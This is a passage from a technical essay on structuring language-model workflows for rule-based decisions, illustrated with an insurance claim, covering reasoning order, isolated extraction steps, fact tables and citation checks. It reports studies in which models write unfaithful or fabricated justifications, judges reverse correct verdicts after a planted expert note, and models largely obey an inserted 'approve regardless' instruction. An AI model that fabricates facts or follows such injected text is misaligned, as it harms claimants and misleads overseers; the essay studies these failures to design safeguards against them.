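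Two further tests support this explanation. When Devasier fixed the wrong verdict and let LLaDA write the justification, 44% of the justifications supported the right verdict instead. The other 56% supported the wrong one, mostly through bad logic, but 13% of all the justifications contained invented facts. In one, the model rejected a correct date for a judge's confirmation and supplied another, though the evidence contained no dates. Devasier then gave the model these justifications, with words such as "true" and "false" hidden, and had it predict the verdict again. It was right 57.3% of the time, compared with 97.1% when it had justifications written by people.

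These tests used one diffusion model and justifications of about 48 tokens, which leaves little room for reasoning. But a left-to-right model that writes its reasons first also bases its verdict on them, so the benefit of that order depends on how good the reasons are. This is a reason to check the facts and rules before the model reaches its conclusion.

### Explanation before verdict in model judges

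Developers often use language models to judge other models' output, and commonly ask for an explanation before the verdict. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested 13 such judges with and without that explanation. The judges compared pairs of answers to 650 questions, seeing each pair in both orders. A judge was inconsistent on a pair if swapping the answers changed which one it preferred.

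When the answers differed clearly in quality, 10 of the 13 judges became less consistent without an explanation. The results were mixed when all the answers came from the same model and were hard to tell apart. Qwen3-30B's inconsistency rose from 41.3% of pairs to 64.9%, while DeepSeek-V3's fell from 46.7% to 34.9%.

The results only partly support Feng and colleagues' conclusion that weaker judges need the explanation and some of the strongest do not. GPT-4o-mini, one of the least consistent judges on the hard pairs, also improved without an explanation. Qwen3-30B, their example of a weaker model, was more consistent than DeepSeek-V3 when both gave explanations. A judge can also be consistent without being accurate, by preferring the worse answer every time.

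The study compared explaining before the verdict with not explaining, so it tests verdict-first responses only indirectly. Models generate text from left to right, so an explanation written after the verdict cannot change it, although asking for one changes the prompt and may affect the verdict that way. In *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026), three models answered survey questions about affordable housing. When they chose first and explained afterwards, their choices matched the ones they made with no explanation 96.4%, 79.4% and 98.6% of the time. When they explained first, the figures fell to 79.4%, 70.3% and 64.7%. Explaining first changed more choices, but survey questions have no right answers, so we can't tell whether the changes were improvements.

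For simple ratings, explaining first may not be worth the extra tokens. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) used a 32-billion-parameter model as a judge and found that its scores agreed better with human ratings when it gave the score before the explanation. Leaving out the explanation, which the study didn't need, cut each judgement from about 150 tokens to 10.

### Choosing an order

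People don't have to read the result in the order the model worked it out. The cellar's owner shouldn't have to read about hospital days before learning that the insurer has refused the claim. A model that reasons before replying, as Qwen3-8B did in both of Devasier's conditions, can still open its reply with the verdict. Alternatively, a program can collect the facts, rules and conclusion in that order, then print the conclusion at the top of the letter. The reasons in the letter should come from the case record, not from asking the model afterwards to explain the verdict.

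Putting the verdict first is reasonable when a model answers just as well without reasoning beforehand, for example when it sorts incoming letters into claims and complaints. A developer can check this by comparing the model's accuracy on past cases when it gives reasons first and when it doesn't. If accuracy is the same, putting the verdict first uses less compute, but any reasons added afterwards are written to defend the verdict and need checking against the file.

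Reasons should come first when the verdict depends on a calculation, an exception or several conditions. If the model fills in a form, the fields for facts and rules should come before the verdict field. If a model reasons privately before it replies, the order probably matters less for accuracy, so the developer can choose whichever order is easier to read.

A fair test of the two orders would use the same final answer line in both and count unreadable answers separately from wrong ones. It would also compare how often each order produces fabricated justifications, which none of these studies did.

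## How strictly to separate the steps

Asking for reasons before the verdict controls the order in which a model writes, but not what it has already read. Suppose a claims handler writes "Looks late to me, but please check" at the top of the cellar file. A model that reads this note may leave the hospital stay out of its list of facts, even though it hasn't written a verdict yet.

A preferred verdict can affect the facts a model states. The model may take the verdict from the prompt, as with the handler's note, form it while reading the file, or pick it up from its own earlier text. Even when the list of facts is complete, the model may disregard it in the concluding step. The information given to the model at each step mostly determines which of these problems a workflow prevents.

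### Four designs

The loosest design is a single-step answer with headings for facts, rules and conclusion. The headings keep the model from writing its verdict before the facts, and they make a missing fact easier to notice. But the model reads the handler's note before it writes anything, so the note can still influence the whole answer, and each section can still influence the next.

In a shared conversation, a program asks for the facts in one call, the rules in the next and the conclusion in a third. The main benefit is that a clerk or another program can correct the list of facts between calls. But each call includes everything that came before, so the model still sees the handler's note and its own earlier output.

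With isolated contexts, the fact-finding call receives the file and a neutral question, such as "On which dates was the owner in hospital?" It doesn't receive the question of whether to pay or the handler's note, so the note can't directly influence the extraction. The concluding call receives only the case record. The model may still form an impression from the file. Someone also has to choose the questions, and if they all concern the filing date and none concerns time in hospital, the record can be misleading even if every fact in it is true.

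In the strictest design, ordinary code runs the last step. It takes the judgements "met" and "not met" and applies the rule that payment requires both conditions, so the model can't override the record at that step. But the code would treat an invented discharge date the same as a real one, and the handler's note may have been in the model's input when it judged the conditions. Using code for the last step therefore protects the facts only if the earlier steps are isolated too.

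### An experiment with isolated subquestions

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compared free reasoning with two degrees of separation. The study tested an early Claude model, built on the same base as Claude 1.3, on 1,200 multiple-choice questions, 300 from each of four sets. Two sets had questions that require several facts, one covered elementary science, and one covered common misconceptions.

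One question was whether the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore. With chain of thought, the model wrote free-form reasoning and then an answer. With subquestions in one context, it wrote a subquestion about when The Shins formed and answered 1996, wrote another about Paramore and answered 2004, and then chose "yes", all in one response.

With isolated subquestions, the model wrote a list of subquestions, and separate calls answered them without seeing the original question. The model could insert those answers into later subquestions and repeat the process. A final call received the original question and all the subquestions and answers.

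The researchers measured accuracy and ran three tests of faithfulness. In the truncation test, they cut the reasoning off after each step and asked for an answer each time. A model that reaches its usual answer from the first step alone probably didn't need the rest. The score is higher when the model needs more of the reasoning before it settles on that answer.

For the corruption test, they had the model insert a mistake into one step and continue the reasoning from there. They then checked whether the final answer changed and repeated this for three randomly chosen steps in each piece of reasoning.

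The biased-context test averages the drop in accuracy across two experiments. In one, the user suggested a wrong option and added "but I'm curious to hear what you think". In the other, the right option was A in every worked example in the prompt, and the researchers counted only questions whose right answer was not A. The reasoning they inspected never mentioned either cue, so a drop suggests that something other than the stated reasons affected the answer.

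| Measure | Chain of thought | Subquestions in one context | Isolated subquestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Truncation sensitivity (score) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by corruption | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Change in accuracy under bias (points) | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |
| – after a wrong suggestion | −21.3 | −29.1 | −9.2 |
| – when A was right in every example | −1.2 | −2.8 | +2.1 |

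Isolating the subquestions made the reasoning more faithful on all three measures but lowered accuracy by 4.2 points compared with chain of thought. The model scored 79.7% with worked examples and no reasoning, so isolation kept only about a third of the accuracy gain from chain of thought.

Answering subquestions in one context did not reduce bias. It made the answers much more sensitive to corruption, but a wrong suggestion did more damage than it did with chain of thought. Radhakrishnan and colleagues still rate this method as more faithful than chain of thought overall, because they average the three tests. That average hides a difference that matters for fabricated justifications, since a model that can see the suggestion can write a neat series of questions and answers that supports it. Only isolating the subquestions reduced the damage, and nearly all the evidence for that comes from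 the wrong-suggestion experiment. The other cue had little effect on any of the three methods, and the researchers attribute the 2.1-point gain to noise.

Even when the model answered subquestions in isolation, scores fell 9.2 points after a wrong suggestion. The model still saw the original question, including the suggestion, when it wrote the subquestions and when it chose the final answer, so the suggestion could influence what it asked and how it used the replies. A workflow that also hides the handler's note from those two steps would be stricter than any method tested in this experiment.

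Whether isolation improves accuracy depends on how many cases carry a wrong suggestion. If a share *q* of cases carries one and the rest carry no suggestion, chain of thought gets 86.0 − 21.3*q* per cent right and isolated subquestions get 81.8 − 9.2*q* per cent. The two are equal when *q* is about 0.35. Below that, isolation would produce fewer correct verdicts, so the argument for it would have to be that the model gives better reasons.

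### Whether a conclusion should follow corrupted reasoning

The corruption test rewards a model for changing its answer when its reasoning changes, which is desirable only if the reasoning is sound. Suppose the extraction step records the owner's discharge as 10 March when the file has 10 April. A concluding step given only the record will count 35 days and treat the claim as late. A model that still had the file might notice the conflict and use the right date, but the test would count its unchanged answer as a sign of unfaithfulness.

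Making the last step depend on the record is most useful when someone checks the record first, because correcting an error, such as a wrong hospital date, will then correct the verdict. Without that check, a strict workflow carries the error into the verdict. One compromise is to let the last step report a conflict or gap in the record but not change the record, so that the program can send the question back to the extraction step.

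Even with the isolated method, the model's answers depended only partly on its reasoning. Radhakrishnan and colleagues judged that over two-thirds of the corrupted samples contained an error that should almost certainly have changed the answer. If that share holds for isolated subquestions, where 33.6% of answers changed, the model kept its answer in at least half of the cases with such an error. The final call still included the original question, so the model could answer it from memory. This is less likely in a real insurance claim, where the facts are new to the model.

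### How errors accumulate

The more facts a case is split into, the more accurate each one has to be for all of them to be right. If each of ten facts has a 98% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is about 82% (0.98¹⁰). To raise that chance to 95%, each fact would have to be right about 99.5% of the time.

A single-step answer may depend on the same ten facts, so separation doesn't create this problem. But an isolated concluding step can't go back to the file to correct a mistake. A flawed record doesn't always lead to a wrong verdict. For example, the cellar claim would still be on time if the discharge date were wrong by a day.

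The calculation uses a general formula from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025), which gives the chance of completing *t* steps without error as *pᵗ*, where *p* is the accuracy of each step. This assumes that *p* stays constant, that errors are independent and that the model never corrects itself. In practice, errors may cluster. If the hospital's letter is illegible, for example, the admission and discharge dates will probably both be wrong. Clustering concentrates the errors in fewer records, so more records are free of errors than the formula predicts.

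A shared conversation can have the opposite effect, because one mistake makes others more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first word, but by the fifteenth it had made a mistake in more than half the runs. The researchers then inserted wrong totals into the conversation history. The more errors they added, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, and larger models were no more resistant. Models that reasoned before each answer were largely unaffected, so this argument for isolation is weaker for current reasoning models.

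A model may also judge the results of its own earlier step too generously. In *From Inertia to Objectivity*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed models the results of a web search that had found nothing relevant, so the right decision was to search again. Nearly all the models did better, by roughly 15% to 30%, when the results appeared as outside information than when the conversation showed the model issuing the search itself. A model that has just extracted the facts may likewise be a poor judge of whether it found enough of them.

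Zhang and colleagues then built a search agent that filters web pages and checks its final reasoning in isolated contexts. With GPT-4o, it solved 61.8% of 165 research tasks, compared with 59.4% without the isolated filter and 57.0% without the isolated check. Those gaps are only four and eight tasks. They also warn that an isolated filter can discard a page the agent needed.

Results from document review are weaker still. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, had a model look for 150 planted errors in 30 programs, tutorials and scripts. A fresh session had an F1 score of 28.6%, and the session that had produced the work scored 27.1%. The difference was not statistically significant, and the fresh session also lacked the original request, so the comparison doesn't test isolation alone. Song's earlier *Cross-Context Review* (2026) showed more clearly that second reviews worked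 better in a fresh session than in the one that had done the first review. Both results come from a single model and artificial errors.

### Extra calls and lost context

Finding ten facts in separate calls, then using one call for the rules and one for the conclusion, takes twelve calls instead of one. If each fact-finding call reads an entire 10,000-token file, those ten calls alone use 100,000 tokens of input. They can run at the same time, so the delay need not grow twelvefold, but the conclusion has to wait for the slowest of them. Asking for all ten facts in one call uses fewer tokens, but an early mistake can then affect later entries.

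Isolating the steps doesn't always use more tokens. Zhang and colleagues' search agent used 33% fewer than the system it extended, mainly because it took in less text. An insurer's file has a fixed length, so a claims workflow may not save tokens this way.

Losing context may be a bigger problem than the extra calls. Radhakrishnan and colleagues found that the model sometimes wrote subquestions that made no sense on their own, then repeated them when it failed to get an answer. In the cellar case, "When did it end?" can't be answered in a call that leaves out the hospital stay. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) found that weaker models are less reliable at splitting up questions. An insurer that applies the same policy to thousands of claims could avoid this by having a person write the questions once.

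A model can also seem to show better judgement only because it has lost information. In a further test, Radhakrishnan and colleagues had users describe their opinions before asking a related question. A model that ignored those opinions would disagree with the user about half the time. With isolated subquestions, the model disagreed in 14.7% of answers, compared with 4.7% for chain of thought. The researchers did not count the higher rate as a success, because the subquestions had probably failed to convey what the user believed.

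The isolated calls in that study had no documents and relied on the model's memory. A claims workflow can give each call the whole file and withhold only the suggested verdict and the question of whether to pay. This should lose much less context than the original method, although the study did not test this approach.

### Whether newer models still need isolation

No study published by November 2026 appears to have repeated the three-way comparison on current reasoning models, so the size of the benefit and the loss of accuracy for those models are unknown.

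*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) removed steps from the reasoning of 16 frontier models and found that most general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, seldom needed any single step. Some models trained to reason depended on their steps more. In *Lie to Me* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged a hint in its reasoning in 74.8% of the cases where the hint had influenced its answer. An earlier study by Chen and colleagues put the figure at 39%, but it used less explicit hints and defined acknowledgement more narrowly. Neither 2026 paper compared answering subquestions in a shared context with answering them in isolation.

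*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence on whether headings and checklists can protect a model from a suggested verdict. It studied models that judge whether a software agent has completed its task. The judges could run code, query databases and inspect files. The researchers added a false note saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. Across four judges and five sets of tasks, the note overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that had been correct without it.

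The two Claude judges usually found the right evidence. In 67% and 75% of their harmful reversals, they investigated much as before, reached the correct conclusion, and then changed the verdict to agree with the expert. The smaller judges more often invented supporting evidence or stopped investigating too soon.

Brown and colleagues also tried a checklist that resembles headed steps in one response. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to work out the requirements, cite specific evidence for each and pass the work only if it had evidence for all of them. With the false note still in view, the checklist lowered the share of correct verdicts overturned only from 18% to 16%. A one-line warning not to rely on earlier reviews lowered it to 5%. The researchers wrote that warning knowing what kind of note the model would see, so it may work less well against other cues. The checklist's small effect fits the older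 finding that structure in a shared context does little against bias, and a warning may be worth trying before isolating the steps.

The same study gives a reason not to hide earlier opinions altogether. When the judge was wrong without the note, a note giving the right verdict corrected it 30% of the time. About a third of those corrections came from better investigation. Brown and colleagues would rather judges tested an earlier verdict against the evidence than never saw it. A claims workflow could keep part of this benefit by passing on any facts in the handler's note, such as a second filing date, but not the handler's opinion.

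The effect of a suggestion depends heavily on the model. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) had ten models answer questions by searching a small collection of invented documents. When the user named a wrong answer and asked the model to check it, accuracy fell by 43.5 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 42.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the researchers detected no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5. Sonnet 4.6 was also the judge that the expert's note misled in 18% of cases, so a model that resists a user's tentative guess may still follow a confident expert.

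For the two GPT models, the wrong suggestion did harm mostly during the search. With it, the share of trials in which they found any document supporting the right answer fell by 55.5 and 41.0 percentage points. When they did open such a document, they seldom gave the suggested answer. Part of the drop may be due to the simple keyword search, which favours documents containing the suggested name. If the same thing happens when a model reads a claims file, isolating only the concluding step would be too late, because the hospital stay would already be missing from the record.

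### Emotional stories and suggested verdicts

Besides suggested verdicts, irrelevant material can include emotional stories. In *The Paradox of Robustness*, Chun and Elkins (2026) tested whether such stories change decisions made under written rules, using nine invented cases about loans, student appeals and emergency care. In one, the rules required a credit score of at least 680 and the applicant had 672, so the right decision was to refuse. The researchers added either a moving account of hardship or a neutral passage of similar length about something like a botanical garden.

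Across eight models and 16,564 valid responses, approval rates with the two kinds of passage differed by 0.1 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to +1.4. The models did respond to relevant changes in the prompt. When the researchers changed a fact that should change the decision, for example by raising the credit score to 700, the models responded correctly 82.2% of the time. Most of the failures came from two student appeals in which the value of the documents was open to interpretation.

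The story also had fairly little effect when Chun and Elkins made it harder for the models to set aside, by placing it among the facts and removing the rules that made such stories inadmissible. The difference rose to 2.4 points, with an interval from −1.1 to +5.8, so a modest effect remains possible. In five immigration cases, the shift was small but statistically detectable, at 0.8 points, and for Llama-3-8B it was 6.1. In one case, which depended on whether a student had made "substantial progress", the estimate was 8.2 points, although the interval included zero. A story may therefore have more influence when the conditions are vague.

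The study has only 581 valid responses from reasoning models (o3-mini and DeepSeek R1), with an interval from −9.3 to +6.5 points. It also measured changes in decisions, so it can't show whether isolation would improve the justifications.

By contrast, when Chun and Elkins inserted a direct instruction to approve regardless, the approval rate rose from 33.8% to 84.8%. Seven of the eight models largely complied, while Claude Haiku 4.5 was almost unaffected.

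These results favour withholding stray instructions and opinions about the verdict, but leaving personal stories in the file. A filter that removed emotional material could also remove facts that the verdict depends on. The cellar's owner might mention the 40 days in hospital only in a distressed letter about a terrible spring, and without that letter the model would have no reason to stop the 30-day clock.

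## Extracting the facts

The extraction step supplies the factual half of the case record. It starts with a list of neutral questions that must be answered to apply the rules. The model then records each fact in a separate entry, with the exact words that support it, their location, and the person or organisation that asserts it.

For the cellar claim, the fact table might look like this:

| Question | Answer | Supporting words and location | Asserted by |
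|---|---|---|---|
| When did the damage occur? | 1 March | "Water came in on 1 March" (claim form, p. 1) | Owner |
| When did the claim arrive? | 14 April | "Received 14 April" (stamp on claim form, p. 1) | Insurer |
| When did the owner enter hospital? | 2 March | "The patient entered hospital on 2 March" (hospital letter, p. 1) | Hospital |
| When did the owner leave hospital? | 10 April | "The patient left hospital on 10 April" (hospital letter, p. 1) | Hospital |
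| How did the water get in? | Up through the floor | "Water rose through the cellar floor" (engineer's report, p. 3) | Engineer |
| Did any pipe leak? | Not stated | None | None |

The hospital stay has two entries because either date could be wrong on its own. An entry saying that the owner "was in hospital and so could not file" would be worse, because a reader who finds the stay in the file may accept the inference too. For the same reason, the fifth entry records only what the engineer reported. Whether that is "groundwater" under the policy is left to the concluding step.

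The last column shows how much each fact depends on one party's word. If the owner had written on the claim form that a pipe burst, the record would need both accounts of the cause, each with its own quotation, and the label "disputed". Choosing between the accounts is part of deciding the case, so the extraction step should leave the dispute open.

### Room for "not stated"

A file often lacks information needed to apply the rules. *What Quality Engineers Need to Know About Generative AI* (2026) gives the example of a maintenance report that mentions an overheated motor but no cause. The model should record the cause as unknown, even though a cooling failure would be a reasonable guess.

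Output forms can discourage models from saying that information is missing. Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, asked thirteen models questions that their inputs could not answer, such as what people thought of a viral post with no visible replies. In free text, GPT-5.5 pointed out the missing replies 98% of the time. When it had to fill in a required field for sentiment, it invented an answer in all 40 trials. Required fields raised the rate of invention to 100% in ten of the thirteen models. The Polish workflow described later had a form that did not allow an empty date, which creates the same risk.

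Adding a "not stated" option may not be enough. Five open models in Usman's tests had such an option but never used it in 203 trials on the three fields where they invented answers. An explicit instruction not to infer sentiment also failed with four of six models. It is safer to have code reject any answer that comes without a quotation from the file.

"Not stated" also has to stay separate from "no". If the engineer tested the pipes and found them sound, the answer to the pipe question is "no", but if nobody mentions the pipes, it is "not stated". Murin (2026), in *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, found that models often confuse the two. GPT-5.4 nano read hospital discharge summaries under three differently worded prompts, with "yes", "no" and "not documented" as the possible answers. Of the disagreements between prompts, 68.6% were between "no" and "not documented",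 and only 1.9% were between "yes" and "no". The instructions already reserved "no" for explicit denials, so a definition alone doesn't solve the problem. Requiring a quotation for every "no" would at least let a reviewer check it.

Wrongly answering "not stated" also causes harm. If the model overlooks the hospital letter, the claim looks late. *ExtractBench* (2026) counts omissions separately from inventions because omissions lose true information rather than adding false information.

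### Extracting before or after the rules are known

A model that extracts facts before receiving the rules can't slant them towards a particular condition, but it also can't select them for relevance. A general list of facts about a flooded cellar would probably include the water and the repair costs, but might omit the hospital stay, which seems irrelevant without the exception clause.

Working from a list of conditions makes the model more likely to find the stay, but each condition also pushes the model to supply an answer. Careful wording can reduce this pressure. For example, "How did the water get in?" is less leading than "Did groundwater cause the damage?"

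In *From Judgments to Issues*, Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026) used DeepSeek V3 to extract facts and legal references from about 330,000 Italian tax judgments. With a single prompt, the model wrote too little about long judgments and missed some of the legal issues, so the researchers had it list the issues first and then extract the facts for one issue at a time. They also warn that too rigid a form can push a model to supply elements that the text doesn't contain. Their second call to the model, which extracts the facts, includes the court's decision on the issue. This is reasonable for describing a case that a court has already decided, but in an open insurance claim, including a decision would suggest a verdict to the model.

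An insurer can combine the two approaches. The first model call uses a prompt that leaves out the policy conditions, and lists every dated event and every account of the cause. The second call answers the neutral questions drawn from the policy. Code then flags any date that appears in only one of the two outputs.

A further pass should look for facts that would defeat the expected verdict. If the record suggests the claim is late, the model searches the file for anything that stops the 30-day period from running. If the record supports payment, it searches for an excluded cause. Running both searches on every claim avoids telling the model which verdict the insurer expects, as pairing opposite conditions does in the concluding step. None of these studies tested such a pass, but Xiao and Yu's finding that a wrong suggestion did most of its harm during the search is a reason to try it.

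Extra passes are probably most useful for long files. Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026), in *ExtractBench*, a separate benchmark with the same name, report that Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 87.9% on documents of up to 10 pages but 27.9% on those of more than 50. Models often read individual values correctly but stopped before the end of a long list. On dense forms, they typically erred by inventing a value for a blank field. The researchers work for the company whose product ranked first, so the ranking needs more caution than the list of errors.

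### Selecting passages before writing

Choosing the evidence before writing has a precedent in research on summaries and long answers, where models usually cited whole documents. In *Attribute First, then Generate*, Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) had a model first copy relevant passages word for word from the sources. Code then searched the sources for each passage and dropped any it couldn't find. The model grouped the remaining passages by planned sentence and wrote each sentence from its group. The passages served as the citations.

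People compared Attribute First with a method in which the model cited whole documents as it wrote. Both methods used Gemini. In the version of Attribute First they assessed, the model planned and wrote its text in one response.

| Task | Method | Sentences fully supported by their citations | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Whole documents | 89.3% | 47 seconds |
| Summaries | Attribute First | 79.9% | 22 seconds |
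| Answers to questions | Whole documents | 87.6% | 59 seconds |
| Answers to questions | Attribute First | 94.4% | 35 seconds |

Checking took roughly half as long because the citations were much shorter, averaging 48 tokens instead of 2,153 for answers to questions. Support improved for answers but fell for summaries. About 42% of the 109 unsupported sentences had partial support, and the missing details were often in the same sentence as the selected passage or the one next to it. The model could still see the surrounding text while it wrote, so it was not limited to the selected passages. A concluding step that receives only the case record could not draw on that text.

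Short passages can also be unclear out of context. In *LAQuer* (Hirsch, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2025), some of the same researchers rewrote each fact to make sense on its own, for example by replacing "they" with "consumers". In a small human check, the passages chosen by Attribute First supported only about 54% of these facts, compared with about 91% for the full documents. The fact table has the same weakness. "The patient left hospital on 10 April" doesn't identify the patient, so the entry should also include the line of the letter that names the owner.

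Another approach is to write first and find citations afterwards. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared this with citing while writing and found a trade-off between how many claims have citations and how often the citations are correct. It recommends adding citations afterwards for most high-stakes uses. In a case record, however, that means looking for support for a statement the model has already made, which risks the rationalisation that staging is meant to prevent.

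*Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) reviewed 134 papers on linking generated text to evidence and found that few methods cited exact passages. Most cited documents (43%) or paragraphs (40%), while 12% cited sentences.

### Errors in extracting facts from criminal judgments

Slovak criminal judgments contain a passage that describes what the offender did. In *What Are the Facts?*, Bendová, Knap and colleagues (2025) had Gemini Flash 2.0 copy this passage from 400 judgments and compared the results with the passages law students had marked. They also tried simple search patterns built from a few stock phrases, and more flexible patterns that allowed for irregular spacing and line breaks.

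| Method | Found a passage | Matched at least 95% of the characters |
|---|---|---|
| Simple patterns | 40.5% | 34.5% |
| Flexible patterns | 97.0% | 89.5% |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 98.75% | 91.75% |
| Flexible patterns, then Gemini where they found nothing | 99.5% | 92.0% |

The flexible patterns did nearly as well as the model because the judgments use standard phrases to introduce the passage. An insurer could likewise use code to read the dates on its own claim form and use the model only for letters and reports.

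Gemini returned nothing for five judgments, which were too long or triggered a safety filter. A claims program should report such a failure as an error, because recording it as "not stated" would wrongly imply that the document had been checked. When the model did return a passage, its recurring error was to include text after the end of the passage or stop too soon. Stopping too soon is dangerous if the passage ends with an exception, which would be left out.

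On 200 judgments chosen for their difficulty, the share of close matches fell to 84%, and the model found no passage in 12%. In nearly all of that 12%, the model had followed the prompt, which described the expected wording too narrowly. The prompt allowed an empty answer with a stated reason, and the model gave one instead of supplying a different passage. A question about a claims file that is too narrow could likewise produce a confident "not stated".

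The researchers also compared 100 of the model's passages with the source text. Only 26 were identical, 71 were 95% to 99% similar, and three were less similar. Small changes are normal even when a model's only task is to copy. Bendová and colleagues corrected these changes by finding the matching passage in each judgment and storing the court's words instead of the model's. Every stored quotation is then genuine, although it may start or end in the wrong place. Extracting the facts was also easier here than in most claims, because the court had already settled them and put them in one passage.

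### What ordinary code can check

A deterministic check can search the file for every quotation. It should ignore differences that don't matter, as Piccioli and colleagues did with capitalization, spaces and punctuation in legal references. Edited quotations need extra rules. According to *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), an ellipsis may skip words, but every visible part must match. The paper also says the search should leave out any word with a bracketed change, such as "[W]here".

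Approximate matching tolerates scanning errors, but it can let through a false fact. Changing "April" to "March" in "The patient left hospital on 10 April" alters only four of 37 characters, so the false version is 89% the same as the true one and would pass an 80% threshold. Dates, amounts and names should therefore match exactly. Replacing the model's quotation with the source text, as Bendová and colleagues did, would restore "April", but the program must also check the answer column against the restored text.

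A failed match doesn't prove that the model invented something. In *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (2026), 7.7% of the supporting passages that Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied fell below an 80% similarity threshold. Excluding passages that interpreted tables and figures, which may contain no sentence to copy, lowered the share to 1.4%.

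Code can also check that the owner left hospital after entering it, that the damage came before the claim, and that the items on a repair bill add up to its total. If the hospital letter gives the length of the stay, code can compare that with the dates. Subtracting 2 March from 10 April gives 39 days, while counting both the first and last day gives 40, so the code must use the policy's counting method.

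These checks miss an accurate quotation used out of context. Suppose the engineer wrote, "The owner first thought a pipe had burst, but I found no leak." The words "a pipe had burst" would pass an exact match and support the opposite of what the engineer found. Storing the whole sentence helps a reviewer notice this, but someone still has to read it. Piccioli and colleagues point out that checking free text automatically takes a second model, which may also make things up.

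If the model omits a fact, there is no quotation to check. Code can partly make up for this by listing every document the record doesn't cite and every date it doesn't use. If the model ignored the hospital letter, the letter would appear on the first list and its dates on the second. This won't catch a fact that the owner stated without a date, such as "I was still on the ward when the deadline passed."

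### How false entries affect the decision

A false entry that passes the checks can influence a model as much as a true one. Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, asked twelve models questions that nobody can reliably answer, such as whether the price of Bitcoin will be higher in 30 days. The models could give a forecast, search the web or decline. Each question came with a panel of market data, in four versions:

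| Panel | Models gave a forecast |
|---|---|
| A few real figures | 24.5% |
| A full set of real figures | 37.6% |
| The full set, with six technical indicators replaced by false values | 38.3% |
| The full set, with every figure false | 36.8% |

The false values came from the same asset on other dates, and Aggarwal adjusted them to make the panel internally consistent, so arithmetic checks would have found no errors. The difference between the fully false and fully real panels was −0.8 percentage points, with a 90% confidence interval from −4.5 to +2.7.

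Results differed greatly between models, and three Claude models account for most of the average effect. Together they gave a forecast for 1.4% of the questions with a few real figures, and for 40.3% with either the fully real or the fully false panel. Of the other models, three nearly always gave a forecast and four never did, though one of those four mostly produced unreadable output.

The experiment shows that a plausible false panel can prompt a model to act. It doesn't show that models ignore the truth of facts that properly decide a case, because even the real figures were not a good reason to make a market forecast. In a related test, where the panel visibly belonged to a different asset, the forecast rate fell to 3.5%. The models did react to an error they could see, but a false discharge date in the case record has no visible sign that it is wrong.

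When a question could be answered from the figures in the panels, such as whether an indicator was above a given value, 99.9% of the models' answers were correct. Misreading the panels therefore doesn't explain the forecasts.

In the related test, the models gave a forecast 54.0% of the time with a full panel, but only 10.2% when Aggarwal told them to judge first whether the question was answerable. A claims workflow could similarly have the model judge whether the record is sufficient before it gives a conclusion. That might expose a missing discharge date, but a record with a false date would still look complete, so the program still has to compare the date with the hospital letter.

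## Citing the governing rules

The other half of the case record is a list of rules. A program gives the model the text of the policy, with an identifier for each clause, and the model selects the clauses relevant to the claim. It may cite a clause only by an identifier from that text, and it must quote the clause's operative words, those that create a duty, a limit or an exception. It also lists any exceptions and definitions that affect the clause. Code then looks up each identifier and compares the quotation with the original.

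For the cellar claim, the rule list might look like this:

| Clause | Operative words | Role | Read with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | "We pay for water damage if you claim in time and no exclusion applies" | Main rule | 7.1, 9.3 |
| 7.1 | "You must claim within 30 days of the damage" | Time limit | 7.2 |
| 7.2 | "Days you spend in hospital do not count" | Exception to 7.1 | 7.3 |
| 7.3 | "A hospital stay includes the days of arrival and departure" | Definition | 7.2 |
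| 9.3 | "We do not pay for damage caused by groundwater" | Exclusion | No definition of "groundwater" found |

Under clause 7.3, both the first and last days of the hospital stay count, so the stay is 40 days. Without the note beside clause 9.3, the concluding step might produce a fabricated definition of "groundwater" and attribute it to the insurer.

Each cited clause needs an edition as well as a number. Suppose that on 1 April, after the damage but before the claim, the insurer issued a new edition that cut the limit to 20 days. Code can compare the dates, but a person must first tell it whether the date of the damage or the date of the claim determines which edition applies. A model that relies on memory could easily cite a rule that is no longer in force. One error that Zhou and colleagues describe is a statement that the general time limit for civil claims in China is two years, although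 China raised it to three in 2017.

A short policy fits in the prompt, but a long code of law may not, so a search has to select the relevant parts. A search for "time limit" might return clause 7.1 without clause 7.2, which mentions only hospital days. To avoid this, when the program retrieves a clause, it can add the rest of that clause's section and every clause linked to it by a cross-reference.

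### Four faults in a citation

A citation can go wrong in four ways, and each needs a different check:

| Fault | Example in the cellar case | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The rule does not exist | The letter cites a duty to telephone within a week | Look up the identifier |
| The model misreads a real rule | The letter treats 30 days as 30 working days | Compare the claim with the full clause |
| The model leaves out a relevant exception | The letter applies clause 7.1 without clause 7.2 | Follow cross-references and read the whole section |
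| The citation is correct, but the model did not rely on it | The letter cites groundwater, but the model would have refused a burst-pipe claim too | Change the rule and see whether the verdict changes |

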